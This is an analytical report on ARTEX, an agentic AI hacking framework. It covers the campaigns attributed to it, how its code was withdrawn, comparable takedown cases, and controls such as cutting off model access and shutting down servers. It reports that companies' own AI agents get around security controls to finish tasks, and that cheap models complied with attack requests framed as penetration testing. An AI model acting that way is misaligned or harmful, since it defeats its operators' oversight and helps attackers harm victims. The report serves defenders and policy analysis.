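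On 15 October Storm-0940 targeted ConnectWise, whose Cloud Backup service protects customers' data in Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. The application needs access to each customer's systems. Storm-0940 had stolen credentials for the application, so the group could try to enter those systems through a connection the customers had already approved. ConnectWise shut down several services on 17 October and began restoring them four days later.

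This attack was possible because of the stolen credentials, and ARTEX sped it up. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) also describes ARTEX as accelerating the compromise. A group with the same credentials but without ARTEX could still have attacked ConnectWise's customers, though probably fewer of them before somebody noticed.

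#### How many customers the attackers entered

The figure of 2,250 comes from this campaign, and published accounts disagree about what it means. A tenant is one organisation's separate space in Microsoft's cloud. The FBI writes that the compromise "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants", which suggests that the attackers got into all of them. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Ties Storm-0940 to Compromised ConnectWise Application Credentials* (2026) describes attempted sign-ins at that many tenants. Microsoft used the word "reach", which could mean successful or attempted access.

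The lower reading is safer because, according to Kapko, Microsoft did not disclose how many customers the group compromised and cautioned that a successful login doesn't necessarily mean that anyone viewed or stole data. In some customers' systems, the agents explored the user directory, changed application credentials to keep a way back in, and altered groups and privileged roles. Fewer than 2,250 organisations suffered this, possibly far fewer.

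According to Kapko's account, the peak of 2,900 attempts a minute came during the earlier password guessing against eight organisations. Microsoft put that figure in the same sentence as the 2,250 tenants, which makes it sound as if the agents tried all those tenants at that speed.

#### How Microsoft identified the attacker

Greig reports that Microsoft identified Storm-0940 because internet addresses published by ConnectWise matched addresses from Microsoft's investigations. Matching addresses can connect an attack to a group, but they don't show which program the group ran. Neither Greig nor Kapko explains how Microsoft identified ARTEX. Microsoft has the login records for its own cloud, so its figures for timing and failed attempts are more trustworthy than an outsider's would be. Its identification of the tool may be just as reliable, but readers can't check it from the news coverage.

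Storm-0940 started guessing passwords three days after Autumn-27 closed the ARTEX page and was attacking ConnectWise's customers four days later. The group already had a working copy of ARTEX, and one week was too short for the end of updates to matter.

### Crafty Falcon in India

On 4 November the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), a government agency, warned of a previously unknown attacker that it calls Crafty Falcon. *India Warns of New AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks Targeting Financial Sector* (Poireault, 2026) lists the targets as non-bank lenders, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges. The attacker often entered through test systems that companies had left open to the internet, moved from there into live systems, and made unauthorised transfers. It tested some transfers with a single rupee before moving large sums, and it also emptied cryptocurrency wallets.

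CERT-In found ARTEX in use against the affected companies, along with two other frameworks, CyberStrikeAI and Cairn. It observed the attacker combining such tools, so no one can say which thefts depended on ARTEX or whether the other two would have been enough without it.

The campaign began before November. Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In* (2026) describes the advisory as an update to a warning that CERT-In sent to a restricted list on 9 October. Some companies that received the warning fixed only part of the problem, and the attackers came back. Prokerala's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026) reports that CERT-In was still hearing of successful intrusions in early November, including at companies that had already taken corrective measures.

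The attacks behind the first warning must have happened by 9 October, a day after the withdrawal. If Crafty Falcon used ARTEX in them, it almost certainly got the code from the official page or while that page was still up. But that warning concerned the misuse of payment interfaces, the connections through which one company's software sends payment instructions to another's. The reports mention ARTEX only in connection with the November advisory. The attackers could have had it from the start or picked it up in October.

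CERT-In issued a broader advisory on 20 November, after finding agentic offensive frameworks in attacks on businesses, government organisations, universities and research institutions. Some digital thefts in India that autumn did not involve ARTEX or any other AI agent. CERT-In treated a run of payment frauds outside the financial sector as a separate problem. In those cases, attackers altered business records and were paid through the normal approval process.

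### Groups that Microsoft named in November

Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026), published on 6 November, reports that another group, the financially motivated Storm-3358, began using ARTEX against financial organisations in October.

Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) adds Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Crystal Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, which brought the list to six names by 25 November. Microsoft uses "Sleet" for groups it links to North Korea and "Typhoon" for those it links to China. Salt Typhoon was already known for breaking into American telephone companies. Microsoft says these groups use ARTEX to speed up work they already did, such as scouting networks and attacking passwords.

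A government-backed group has the staff to carry on without ARTEX or to maintain a private copy for years, so removing the public page was unlikely to hold it back, whenever it got the code. Use by such a group doesn't fit the common picture of ARTEX as a tool that turns beginners into hackers, but both uses can be real.

Much of the growth from one named group to six in five weeks may reflect only what Microsoft was ready to publish, rather than rapid spread. Kapko reports that Microsoft already knew on 21 October of multiple attackers from various regions. Once its analysts could recognise ARTEX, they could also search old records for attacks they had missed.

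Investigators can also recognise ARTEX from evidence on the victim's systems. *ARTEX Intrusions*, by the security monitoring company Huntress, describes an intruder that ran more than 270 commands in an hour and lists traces peculiar to ARTEX, including internal identifiers that the program leaks. These traces are better evidence than speed alone, since any automated tool can be fast. But a fork that keeps the relevant code would leave the same traces, so investigators probably can't use them to tell which copy an attacker had or when the attacker got it.

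### The reported breach of a US spy agency

There is very little evidence for the much more dramatic claim that not even the CIA had been safe from ARTEX. Landymore (2026) made it in passing in December in *You Know the Fearsome AI Hacker That's Terrorizing the World Right Now?*, a light-hearted article about researchers tricking the program into attacking itself. The only source given for the claim is a link to a New York Times story of 24 November about breaches of spy agencies' computer networks.

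Landymore doesn't say when the breach happened, what the attackers took or how anyone knew that they had used ARTEX. The breach could be real even if the connection to ARTEX is wrong. The claim would be important if true, because an intelligence agency should be far harder to breach than a lender's forgotten test server. But it rests on one sentence in an article about something else, and the breach shouldn't be counted as a documented ARTEX attack unless an investigator explains how they identified the tool.

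### Inside the attackers' consoles

Most of these reports describe attacks that worked well enough to attract attention. Check Point's researchers also saw failures and false successes, because they studied campaigns costing a few hundred dollars from inside the operators' consoles.

If a campaign costs $300 and covers 300 companies, each attempt costs a dollar. A single theft could pay for all the other attempts, so failures hardly matter to the attacker. Using cheap models helps keep the cost down. According to the FBI, models from the Chinese company DeepSeek dominate in the attackers' installations that analysts have examined. These cheap models are capable enough for the job, and analysts saw no sign of them refusing requests that an operator presented as penetration testing.

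The false successes matter more to investigators. If a console lists 20 companies as breached, some may not have been, and an analyst who counted them all without asking the companies could overstate the damage. The operators may be misled too, since they barely supervise the attack and rely mainly on the agents for information about it.

Skilled groups are more likely to hide their consoles, so the consoles Check Point could study may make ARTEX attacks look clumsier than attacks by Storm-0940 or Salt Typhoon.

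### When the attackers got the code

The published dates settle the question for some attackers and leave it open for others.

| Attacker | Earliest known use of ARTEX | Reported by | Had ARTEX before 8 October? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed attackers | August | FBI, 13 November | Yes |
| Storm-0940 | September | Microsoft, 21 October | Yes |
| South Korean bank attacker | Late September to early October | CrowdStrike, 7 October | Yes |
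| Storm-3358 | October | Microsoft, 6 November | Not established |
| Crafty Falcon | By 4 November | CERT-In, 4 November | Not established |
| Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Crystal Typhoon, Salt Typhoon | By 25 November | Microsoft, 25 November | Not established |

The attackers in the two best-documented cases, the South Korean thefts and the ConnectWise compromise, already had ARTEX when Autumn-27 withdrew it from GitHub, so the withdrawal could not stop them from using it.

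Autumn-27 could have kept the official copy from Storm-0940 only by removing it before the group first used ARTEX in September, when nobody had publicly reported any misuse. Microsoft published its findings on the group three to seven weeks after that first use. A developer who waits for public evidence of abuse will usually act after at least one attacker has a copy.

No known public report shows that a named group first obtained ARTEX after 8 October. Storm-3358 is the closest candidate, because Microsoft dates the group's ARTEX attacks to October. But even if the first attack was on 31 October, the group could have cloned the code in August and spent the time in between learning to use it.

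An attack after the withdrawal does not show when a group started using ARTEX. The ConnectWise case alone would suggest that Storm-0940 started a week after the withdrawal, but Microsoft also found activity by the group from September, before the withdrawal.

Only an attacker's copy or communications could prove that the attacker obtained ARTEX after its removal from GitHub. For example, finding the English translation on an attacker's server would be good evidence that criminals were getting the program from forks, although the attacker might already have had the Chinese original. A receipt from a seller of the commercial version, or a message asking where to find the program, would also help. Nobody is known to have matched the builds that ReversingLabs collected to the groups in the table.

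The lack of a proven case is weak evidence that no such attackers exist. If one in a hundred of the 7,596 later consoles reported by The Hacker News belonged to a criminal who was new to ARTEX, there would be about 76 such criminals. Some attackers very likely got the program late, and removing every public copy might have stopped them. They are also the hardest to find in published reports, which tend to cover established groups and large thefts.

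### What the attack reports miss

This record includes only attacks that somebody detected, investigated and chose to publish. Poireault reports that Censys thinks ARTEX use could extend far beyond the known campaigns. CrowdStrike similarly called the known cases of AI hacking in general the tip of the iceberg in an interview with 방 (2026), *크라우드스트라이크 "알려진 AI해킹 빙산 일각...6개 에이전트 추적*. Both companies are probably right, because a small business that loses money to an intruder may never learn what software the intruder used, and a bank that repels an attack has little reason to announce it.

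The gaps make it unsafe to compare the number of attacks before and after the withdrawal. Hardly any investigators were looking for ARTEX in August. By November they had descriptions of its behaviour, an FBI alert and customers asking about it, so they would have found more cases even if attackers had used the program no more often. Some attackers from August and September probably went unnoticed, in which case more groups had the code before 8 October than the table shows. Attacks from late November may not be made public until well into 2027.

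People who attribute machine-speed activity in a network to ARTEX may be seeing a different framework. ABC News writes that "ARTEX" has become synonymous with the whole class of AI hacking tools. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) names CyberStrikeAI alongside ARTEX as a key tool for attackers, and Crafty Falcon used both.

Activity that looks like an attack may not be one. In the interview with 방, CrowdStrike said that a company's own AI agents can also get around its security controls to finish an assigned task. Over the previous six months, such agents had set off more detections on CrowdStrike's platform than people had.

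Mistaken attributions to ARTEX are probably more common in the later reports than in the earlier ones. Few people outside the security trade had heard of ARTEX before October, so they were unlikely to blame it by mistake. By December it was the first name that came to mind, and some of the attacks that news stories attribute to it may not have involved Autumn-27's code.

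## Other attempts to remove code

ARTEX is a poor test of whether removing code can work, because Autumn-27 closed only one page and nobody is known to have pursued the copies. Copyright holders went further in November 2026, when they got GitHub to act against networks of thousands of repositories. An earlier campaign against pirated copies of the attack tool Cobalt Strike also targeted the servers that ran them.

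### CyberStrikeAI

The closest parallel to ARTEX is CyberStrikeAI, another agentic offensive framework that attackers had adopted. In *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic, assesses that the framework's original developer, who is based in China, has some ties to the Chinese government.

The security company ThreatBook announced its purchase of the project on 30 September 2026, according to its *News Releases*. Two days later, *ThreatBook acquires CyberStrikeAI in red team push* (Veloso, 2026) reported that the company had promised to keep the open-source version available alongside a new edition for businesses. But on 26 November ThreatBook discontinued the open-source version and announced that it had removed the platform and related projects from GitHub and similar sites. ThreatBook owned the project, so, like Autumn-27, it needed no legal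 ground to withdraw it.

ThreatBook said it ended the free version of CyberStrikeAI because attackers were using it and similar tools at a speed and scale that had recently been unimaginable. Earlier in November, the security company Kaspersky had described evidence of such abuse in a campaign against educational organisations in Africa and Latin America. The Hacker News reports that the attackers used CyberStrikeAI to go from scouting a network to controlling all of it. But ending the free version also removed a competitor to ThreatBook's own paid product. The company had launched a commercial testing service, RedAgents, on 16 October, and now offers a closed-source CyberStrikeAI through that service to verified enterprises only.

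The figures usually given for the project's size when it was removed, more than 1,300 forks and 7,400 stars, come from a page archived on 10 October, nearly seven weeks earlier. The final numbers were probably higher. Independent forks were still up on 30 November.

When ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI, it said the project had more than 6,600 stars. Judging by the October figure, the page seems to have gained about 800 more in ten days, the same period in which ARTEX reached the news. The rise is weak evidence that reports of AI attacks drew people to this kind of tool in general, including one whose official page was still up, although news of the purchase could also explain it.

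#### Consoles since the withdrawal

No separate count of CyberStrikeAI consoles after 26 November seems to be public. *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances* (Abdullahi, 2026), published on 30 November, repeats the total of about 4,200 that Shadowserver had published on 25 November, the day before the withdrawal. That total covers all the frameworks in the scan.

Shadowserver found roughly 500 exposed instances of CyberStrikeAI in the week to 23 November, which is the baseline. In October, ThreatBook claimed that people had deployed the program in more than 2,300 networks. ThreatBook was promoting a purchase and may have counted old installations, but the difference between the two figures also suggests that scanners detect only a minority of installations.

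A few days of new counts would be weak evidence because the totals for the smaller frameworks fluctuate sharply. Comparing the number of new consoles that appear each week with the weekly numbers from before 26 November would be more useful.

### How a DMCA notice works

Copyright owners can ask GitHub to remove infringing copies of their code by sending a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law. The law shields websites from liability for what their users upload if the sites follow its procedure. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* says that damages for a single infringement claim can reach $150,000, which gives the company a strong reason to cooperate.

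The copyright owner should check that they own the work and that neither a licence nor fair use covers the copy, then send GitHub a notice under penalty of perjury. GitHub checks whether the notice meets the legal requirements but leaves the two parties to settle whether the claim is valid. If the notice covers a whole repository, GitHub disables it. If it names only certain files, GitHub gives the repository's owner about one business day to change or delete them, because it can't block individual files. If the owner doesn't, GitHub disables the whole repository.

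A user who thinks the complaint is mistaken can send a counter notice. GitHub then restores the repository unless the copyright owner shows within 10 to 14 days that they have filed a lawsuit. For example, if Autumn-27 complained about an ARTEX fork that follows AGPL-3.0, the fork's owner could cite the licence in a counter notice. GitHub would then restore the fork unless Autumn-27 sued over a copy that the licence permits.

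GitHub has a different process for claims that software circumvents technical protections, such as copy locks. It has lawyers and engineers review these claims, and it leaves the code up when they can't tell whether a claim is valid.

#### When a notice covers the whole fork network

GitHub once disabled every fork automatically along with its parent. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* explained that forks can differ significantly from the parent, and that copyright owners would in future have to investigate and name each one.

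That is a lot of work when a project has thousands of forks, so the current policy has an exception for networks of more than 100 repositories. The owner can review a representative number of forks and swear that they believe all or most of the forks infringe to the same extent as the parent. GitHub may then disable the entire network, though it doesn't promise to. In November 2026 it processed at least two very large networks this way.

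If someone uploads a clone as a new project instead of forking, it starts a separate fork network, even if every file is identical. The copyright owner then has to find that copy and complain again.

Notices on this scale are unusual. GitHub processed 2,661 ordinary takedown notices in 2025, affecting 47,228 repositories, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*. That averages about 18 repositories per notice.

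### The Grand Theft Auto VI port

The publisher Take-Two had released *Grand Theft Auto VI* only for consoles, and programmers on GitHub were trying to make the Xbox Series version run on a PC. Take-Two complained that the project drew on protected parts of the game and broke the licence terms. It also argued that having users supply their own game files didn't avoid the problem.

The public record of the notice is dated 24 November 2026. Take-Two mentioned more than 2,900 forks, and GitHub processed the complaint against 3,007 repositories, including the parent. No court had ruled on Take-Two's claims, and GitHub's procedure didn't require it to wait for a ruling.

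GeekRadar cautions that the total, like any fork count, doesn't measure how many people used the port or how well it worked. Nobody is known to have checked for new uploads since, so the case shows how many forks one complaint can reach within GitHub, but not whether the code stayed off the site.

### Wand-Enhancer

A much larger case that month involved Wand, an app from the company WeMod that lets players cheat in single-player games, for example by giving themselves unlimited health. Wand has a free version and a paid Pro version. An open-source program called Wand-Enhancer altered a user's copy of Wand to unlock Pro features without paying.

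Web Sheriff, an anti-piracy company, sent GitHub a takedown notice on WeMod's behalf. Web Sheriff named only four files but said that "all or most" of the forks infringed too. GitHub processed the notice against the whole network of about 102,000 repositories. In *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub*, Van der Sar found no larger case since GitHub began publishing network sizes in 2021. The previous record was 9,225 repositories. The WeMod notice covered more than twice as many repositories as all the ordinary notices of 2025 combined.

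GitHub also cited its own rule against software that bypasses checks for product licensing keys. That rule covers tools for avoiding payment and does not obviously apply to ARTEX, which falls under the more permissive rules for dual-use security tools.

Wand-Enhancer's fork network was so large because the project came without a finished program. Its instructions told users to fork the project and have GitHub build the program in their fork. It had a little over 33,000 stars and about three forks for every star, whereas projects usually have more stars than forks. A project can have far more forks than stars if using it requires a fork, which is a reason for some caution about dismissing the report that ARTEX had 12,000 forks and at most 2,000 stars. However, no account of ARTEX mentions such a requirement, and people can run it from a clone.

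GitHub contacted some or all of the affected owners before disabling anything. By 11 November Wand-Enhancer's developer had deleted the four files from the repository and its history. When Van der Sar checked later that month, the original repository was online with about 1,100 forks, around 1% of the earlier number. The live forks that Van der Sar examined carried the new notice about the deletion, so they probably came from the cleaned version. At least some older forks were still disabled.

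The developer stopped maintaining Wand-Enhancer on 20 November and pointed users to another program that doesn't advertise a way to unlock Pro. WeMod had almost completely succeeded on GitHub, but people who had already built the patcher still had it on their computers. WeMod can probably break those copies by updating Wand, because a patcher has to match the program it alters.

WeMod had already complained to GitHub in 2024 about a different Pro unlocker and 47 forks of it, and GitHub accepted part of the complaint. People still wanted free Pro features, and two years later Wand-Enhancer had about 2,000 times as many copies. Users who lose ARTEX can likewise switch to other frameworks.

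### Movix

Movix is a French pirate streaming site whose developers published its code on GitHub. ALPA, a French anti-piracy group whose members include the local arms of Hollywood studios, has spent most of 2026 trying to get that code removed.

GitHub blocked the first repository on 26 March, the day ALPA complained, and a second one from the same account on 14 April. A new account appeared two weeks later and had posted another copy by early May. ALPA didn't complain about this copy until 22 September, more than four months later, and GitHub blocked it the next day. ALPA's fourth notice, on 12 November, listed 38 forks that it described as exact copies, and those that TorrentFreak checked were down a day later.

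The code was back on GitHub long before that fourth notice. In *Pirate Site Movix's Source Code Survives Four Rounds of GitHub Takedowns*, Van der Sar found another new account and repository, both created on 24 September, less than a day after the previous block. The repository had 21 forks, and its owner last updated it on 15 November. Nearly eight months passed between the first block and that update, and the main copy was missing from GitHub for at most about six weeks of that time.

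GitHub acted quickly every time, so the delay came mostly from ALPA. But if ALPA had acted faster, new copies might simply have been uploaded sooner. The updates to the newest copy carry the name of a user whom ALPA had asked GitHub to ban in April. That user's account was still active in November. GitHub's policy lets it close the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances and in its sole discretion", and it hasn't explained why it left this one open. GitHub generally opposes automatic bans after a set number of complaints, because developers who routinely fork popular projects could lose their accounts when somebody complains about a project they had copied. A ban would also have been easy to evade by opening another account.

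The legal basis for ALPA's request was also odd. In its November notice, ALPA claimed that its members owned the titles "listed below" but listed none. It also cited a Paris court order that required four French internet providers to block Movix and 21 other sites, but the order wasn't directed at GitHub. ALPA's members own films, but the notice was about the site's software. GitHub blocked the forks anyway, which fits its practice of leaving the parties to resolve whether a claim is valid.

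GitHub handled each of these complaints within a day, while Andy Brice waited 24 days for it to remove a fake installer that scanners had flagged as malware. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but the law gives GitHub a specific reason to answer copyright owners quickly that doesn't apply to complaints about hacking tools.

### Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a commercial penetration testing program that dates from 2012. The security company Fortra bought it in 2020. Testers use it to imitate an intruder, but for years intruders used pirated copies themselves. Microsoft estimates that hackers tried to infect roughly 1.5 million devices with such copies in two years. Attackers also used a cracked copy to help disable most of the computer systems of Ireland's health service in 2021.

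A Cobalt Strike operator places a small program called a beacon on each victim's machine, and the beacon receives commands from the operator's server. If investigators get that server or its domain name taken offline, the operator loses contact with the infected machines.

In March 2023 a federal court in New York issued an order that let Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, through which healthcare companies share threat information, pursue this infrastructure by notifying internet providers and national computer emergency response teams, which helped disconnect the servers. Candid.Technology's *Microsoft partners with Fortra and Health-ISAC to fight Cobalt Strike abuse* explains that the case combined the court order with copyright claims. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) describes the operation as broader and more complex than the company's earlier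 ones, which had disrupted the control servers of one malware family at a time.

In July 2024 a police operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency gave service providers in 27 countries a list of 690 internet addresses linked to criminal use of Cobalt Strike. By March 2025 providers had taken down 593 of them, or 86%.

#### The reported 80% fall

Fortra announced in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike had fallen by 80% in two years. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* adds that the partners had seized more than 200 domains. The average time between a server's detection and its takedown was under one week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide. Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) credits much of that speed to automation, which identifies servers, verifies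 them and sends notices to their hosting providers.

The sources differ on what fell by 80%. Fortra's page refers to copies "in circulation", The Record's headline to malicious use, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Number of Unauthorized Cobalt Strike Copies Plummets 80%* to software observed in the wild. The last is the most plausible, because Fortra can count the servers it detects, much as Shadowserver counts ARTEX consoles, but nobody can count the files on criminals' private computers.

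On that reading, the campaign greatly reduced the number of visible servers running pirated Cobalt Strike, but criminals may have kept about as many copies as before. Some operators may have hidden their servers better or moved to rival tools. The Record gives no starting or final count, and the percentage comes from the company that sells Cobalt Strike, although Microsoft also called the effort a success. These appear to be the latest published results, so it is unclear whether the fall lasted.

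Despite those doubts, this is the best evidence that a sustained campaign can reduce the use of an attack tool that criminals already have. The campaign took two years and the cooperation of companies, courts, hosting providers and police, and it still left about a fifth of the copies investigators had been seeing.

### Why some removals achieved more

| Case | Who acted | Legal ground | What they reached | What remained |
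|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEX | Its developer | None needed | The original repository | Forks, translations and private copies |
| CyberStrikeAI | Its owner, ThreatBook | None needed | ThreatBook's own pages | Independent forks and private copies |
| Grand Theft Auto VI port | Take-Two, through GitHub | Copyright | 3,007 repositories | Not known |
| Wand-Enhancer | WeMod, through GitHub | Copyright and a GitHub rule | About 102,000 repositories | The original without four files, now retired |
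| Movix | ALPA, through GitHub | Copyright | Three repositories and 38 forks | A fresh copy with 21 forks |
| Cobalt Strike | Fortra, Microsoft, Health-ISAC and police | Copyright, a court order and police requests | 593 addresses and over 200 domains | About a fifth of the copies seen before |

The number of copies mattered less than one might expect. WeMod dealt with about 102,000 repositories in one notice, while ALPA couldn't get rid of a project with a few dozen forks. GitHub's exception for large networks makes thousands of near-identical forks almost as easy to remove as a hundred. Removing the English translation of ARTEX and its 6,900 forks would be manageable if anyone had a valid complaint against it.

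Movix survived because somebody kept putting it back. Wand-Enhancer's developer cooperated and then gave up, and the thousands of people who had forked the project only to build a free program apparently had little interest in defending it. ARTEX probably has both committed and indifferent fork owners. Most may never notice if their copy disappears, but one committed person with a clone can start again, and one of the hosts Cox interviewed had already refused to remove a copy.

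Old copies of ARTEX also stay useful for longer than old copies of Wand-Enhancer, which alters an app that WeMod controls. Nobody controls all the networks that ARTEX attacks. Cobalt Strike is a better comparison, because the pirated copies that Microsoft and Fortra pursued were mostly outdated, and criminals had found them useful for years. Autumn-27's refusal to publish updates may therefore discourage attackers less than it would people who want free features in a game app.

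Removing code works best before people start copying it. If ALPA had complained about the third Movix repository in May, there would have been fewer forks to pursue in November. People had already started copying ARTEX before anyone publicly reported abuse.

All the actions through GitHub depended on an owner who could say the copies were unauthorised. AGPL-3.0 authorises most copies of ARTEX, and ThreatBook has the same difficulty if CyberStrikeAI's forks follow that project's open-source licence. But if a customer leaked ThreatBook's closed-source enterprise edition, ThreatBook could send GitHub a notice against every copy.

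The notices to GitHub also did not apply to copies on other sites or private machines. The Cobalt Strike campaign avoided this problem by targeting servers wherever they were, so it did not have to find every copy of the program. A similar campaign could disrupt ARTEX attacks, because the agents run on the operator's server and stop when it does. But a process that takes up to two weeks on average would often be too late, because many exposed ARTEX consoles are gone within eight days, according to The Hacker News's figures.

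Choosing the targets would also be harder. A pirated copy of Cobalt Strike is unlawful no matter who runs it, so Fortra and its partners could separate suspect servers from those of paying customers. But an attacker's copy of ARTEX can be as properly licensed as a tester's, so investigators would have to connect each server to an attack. Shadowserver's decoys recorded traffic from only a small fraction of the addresses running agentic frameworks.

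## Evidence on controls other than removing code

An attacker with a copy of ARTEX still needs a language model to drive the agents, a server to run the program on and a target with a weakness to exploit. Model providers, hosting companies and potential victims can each act on one of these without finding copies of the code. They can also stop people who installed ARTEX months ago, which removing the code from GitHub cannot do.

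### Cutting off the language model

ARTEX's agents rely on a model to choose each step, so an installation that loses access to its model cannot continue until the operator connects another. A company that runs a model on its own computers can cut an operator off immediately by closing the operator's account. The company doesn't need to know where the operator's server is or which fork it runs.

Providers close accounts for misuse. Google (2026) reported in February, five months before ARTEX was published, that it had disabled accounts linked to malicious activity and strengthened its Gemini models against misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says it used each case to improve its safeguards and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

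These are the providers' own accounts. They show that providers catch some attackers, but not how many of those attackers carried on with a different model. There seems to be no public figure for how many ARTEX users any provider has blocked. Anthropic's report covers only about the first five weeks after ARTEX's release.

Restricting only the most capable models would probably not be enough. The misuse cases in Anthropic's report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), involved the more powerful Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they may not be typical, but these attackers evidently found the less powerful models worth using.

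#### The models in the South Korean case

The attacker who stole customer data from the South Korean banks used models from three companies. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's finding that the ARTEX installation ran mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and Grok 4.6, from xAI, in Claude Code sessions. If one of the companies had closed the attacker's account, the attacker could have switched to the others' models.

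Anthropic could not have cut off DeepSeek, which did most of the work in ARTEX. Headlines said that the attacker used Claude, but Claude Code is a program that can work with other companies' models, and the models CrowdStrike named were not Anthropic's. Bot Mutiny points out that it is unclear which model ran the attacker's other Claude sessions. The Korea Times reports that the attacker asked Claude about marketplaces for stolen Korean data, so Anthropic may have had some requests to act on.

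DeepSeek might not have known whom to cut off either. CrowdStrike thought the attacker had "likely" reached its model through a reseller.

#### Resold and stolen access

A reseller opens accounts with model providers and passes its customers' requests on for a fee. Many customers have innocent reasons to use a reseller, such as a lower price or a single bill for several models. The provider sees only the reseller's account, where a thief's requests may be mixed with those of students and software companies. Closing the account cuts off all of these customers, and the reseller can open another. The reseller could drop a single customer, but it earns money from every request and may prefer not to check what its customers are doing.

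Censys found AI gateway or reseller software on 43 of the 1,465 hosts it counted with an exposed ARTEX console, or about 3%, according to Poireault. A gateway sends requests to several models and keeps the access keys in one place, and many ordinary companies run one. Some operators of these hosts may have been selling access, while others may only have wanted an easy way to switch models. The count also misses operators who buy from a reseller, because buyers don't need special software. The figure therefore doesn't measure how common resold access is among ARTEX users.

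Criminals can also steal access. In August, before ARTEX was widely known, Zorz (2026) reported in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* that Anthropic had begun locking accounts whose login sessions had been stolen by malware. The same month, Microsoft (2026) described attackers targeting companies' AI systems, including a gateway, because such systems hold many credentials in one place. Neither report concerns ARTEX. But a thief using a stolen account looks like an established customer, and the provider can't lock out the thief without temporarily locking out the owner too.

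Resold access is also a concern outside South Korea. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November that attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

#### Models that anyone can download

Some developers, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, have published their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. An operator who runs such a model on their own hardware has no account that anyone can close. The developer can stop publishing the weights but can't delete the copies people already have. Autumn-27 had the same problem with ARTEX.

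Running a large model takes expensive processors, so many operators will still pay a company to run it for them. That company can ban them, but many others can offer the same downloadable model, so a banned customer can switch to another company.

Attackers might lose little if they had to rely on these models. In Tracebit's test with traps, an ARTEX fork did better with GLM-5.3 than with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The test was small, but it gives no reason to think attackers need an American model. The FBI says DeepSeek's models already dominate in the attackers' installations that analysts have examined. Most of those installations could therefore keep running even if OpenAI and Anthropic blocked all their ARTEX users.

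Stricter blocking would also affect authorised testers, because a provider can't see whether the owner of a network has agreed to a test. The provider could ask testers to prove who they are, but established security firms could do that more easily than independent researchers.

### Shutting down servers

Many ARTEX installations run on servers rented from hosting companies. A company that disconnects one of these servers stops the agents running on it and may also destroy the operator's record of targets and weaknesses, unless the operator has a backup. The company usually doesn't need a court order, because hosting contracts commonly forbid attacks on other people's systems.

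In early November, two blocks of identical servers, each on a single provider's network, made up 44% of the hosts Censys found. Those two providers could have had a large effect by shutting the servers down. But whoever set up the blocks had apparently automated the work and could probably have repeated it with another provider. They also may not have been attackers.

Running ARTEX isn't proof of a crime, so a hosting company needs some evidence of an attack. Censys's scans are a starting point. According to Poireault, 155 of the hosts also ran something else that Censys classes as a threat, and 32 had publicly readable folders of tools for various stages of an attack. These included implants, which are programs that an intruder leaves on a victim's machine. A red team might keep the same tools on a server, so a careful company would take the time to ask the customer for an explanation before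 disconnecting the server.

No hosting company is known to have announced shutting down ARTEX consoles. Some may well have done so after complaints, but hosting companies seldom publicise such decisions.

#### Why most consoles disappear quickly

Quiet enforcement by hosting companies probably doesn't explain why the median console in Intezer's data stayed reachable for only eight days. Even the well-organised campaign against pirated Cobalt Strike took up to two weeks on average to get a server taken down, and hosting companies are unlikely to have worked at a similar pace against ARTEX without anyone mentioning it.

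The long-lived consoles are further evidence against enforcement. Intezer found 1,458 that stayed reachable for at least 30 days. Because the data end on 24 November, all of these must have been first seen by 25 October. About 3,000 to 4,000 consoles had appeared by then, counting the 831 from before the withdrawal and 900 to 1,300 new ones each week afterwards. Between a third and a half of them therefore stayed up for at least 30 days, although anyone could find them by searching for a browser icon.

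Operators had several reasons to take down or hide a console themselves. Many people rent servers for only a few days at a time, and someone who installed ARTEX out of curiosity may have soon lost interest. Attackers change servers to avoid being traced. Some operators probably put their console behind a firewall after learning from the news that strangers could see it.

Scanning companies could use their existing records to investigate further whether hosting companies disconnected the servers or operators hid the consoles. If a hosting company disconnects a server, all services at that address stop responding at once. If the operator only hides the console, the server's other services usually keep responding. If many unrelated consoles disappeared from one provider's network on the same day, that would also suggest that the provider had acted.

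#### What a shutdown can interrupt

In some ARTEX intrusions, attackers reached privileged access in less than three hours. If a hosting company shuts down their server the morning after a complaint, it is too late for those victims but can still protect later ones. Storm-0940 guessed passwords at eight organisations over four days, and a shutdown on the second day would have forced the group to rebuild or use other servers.

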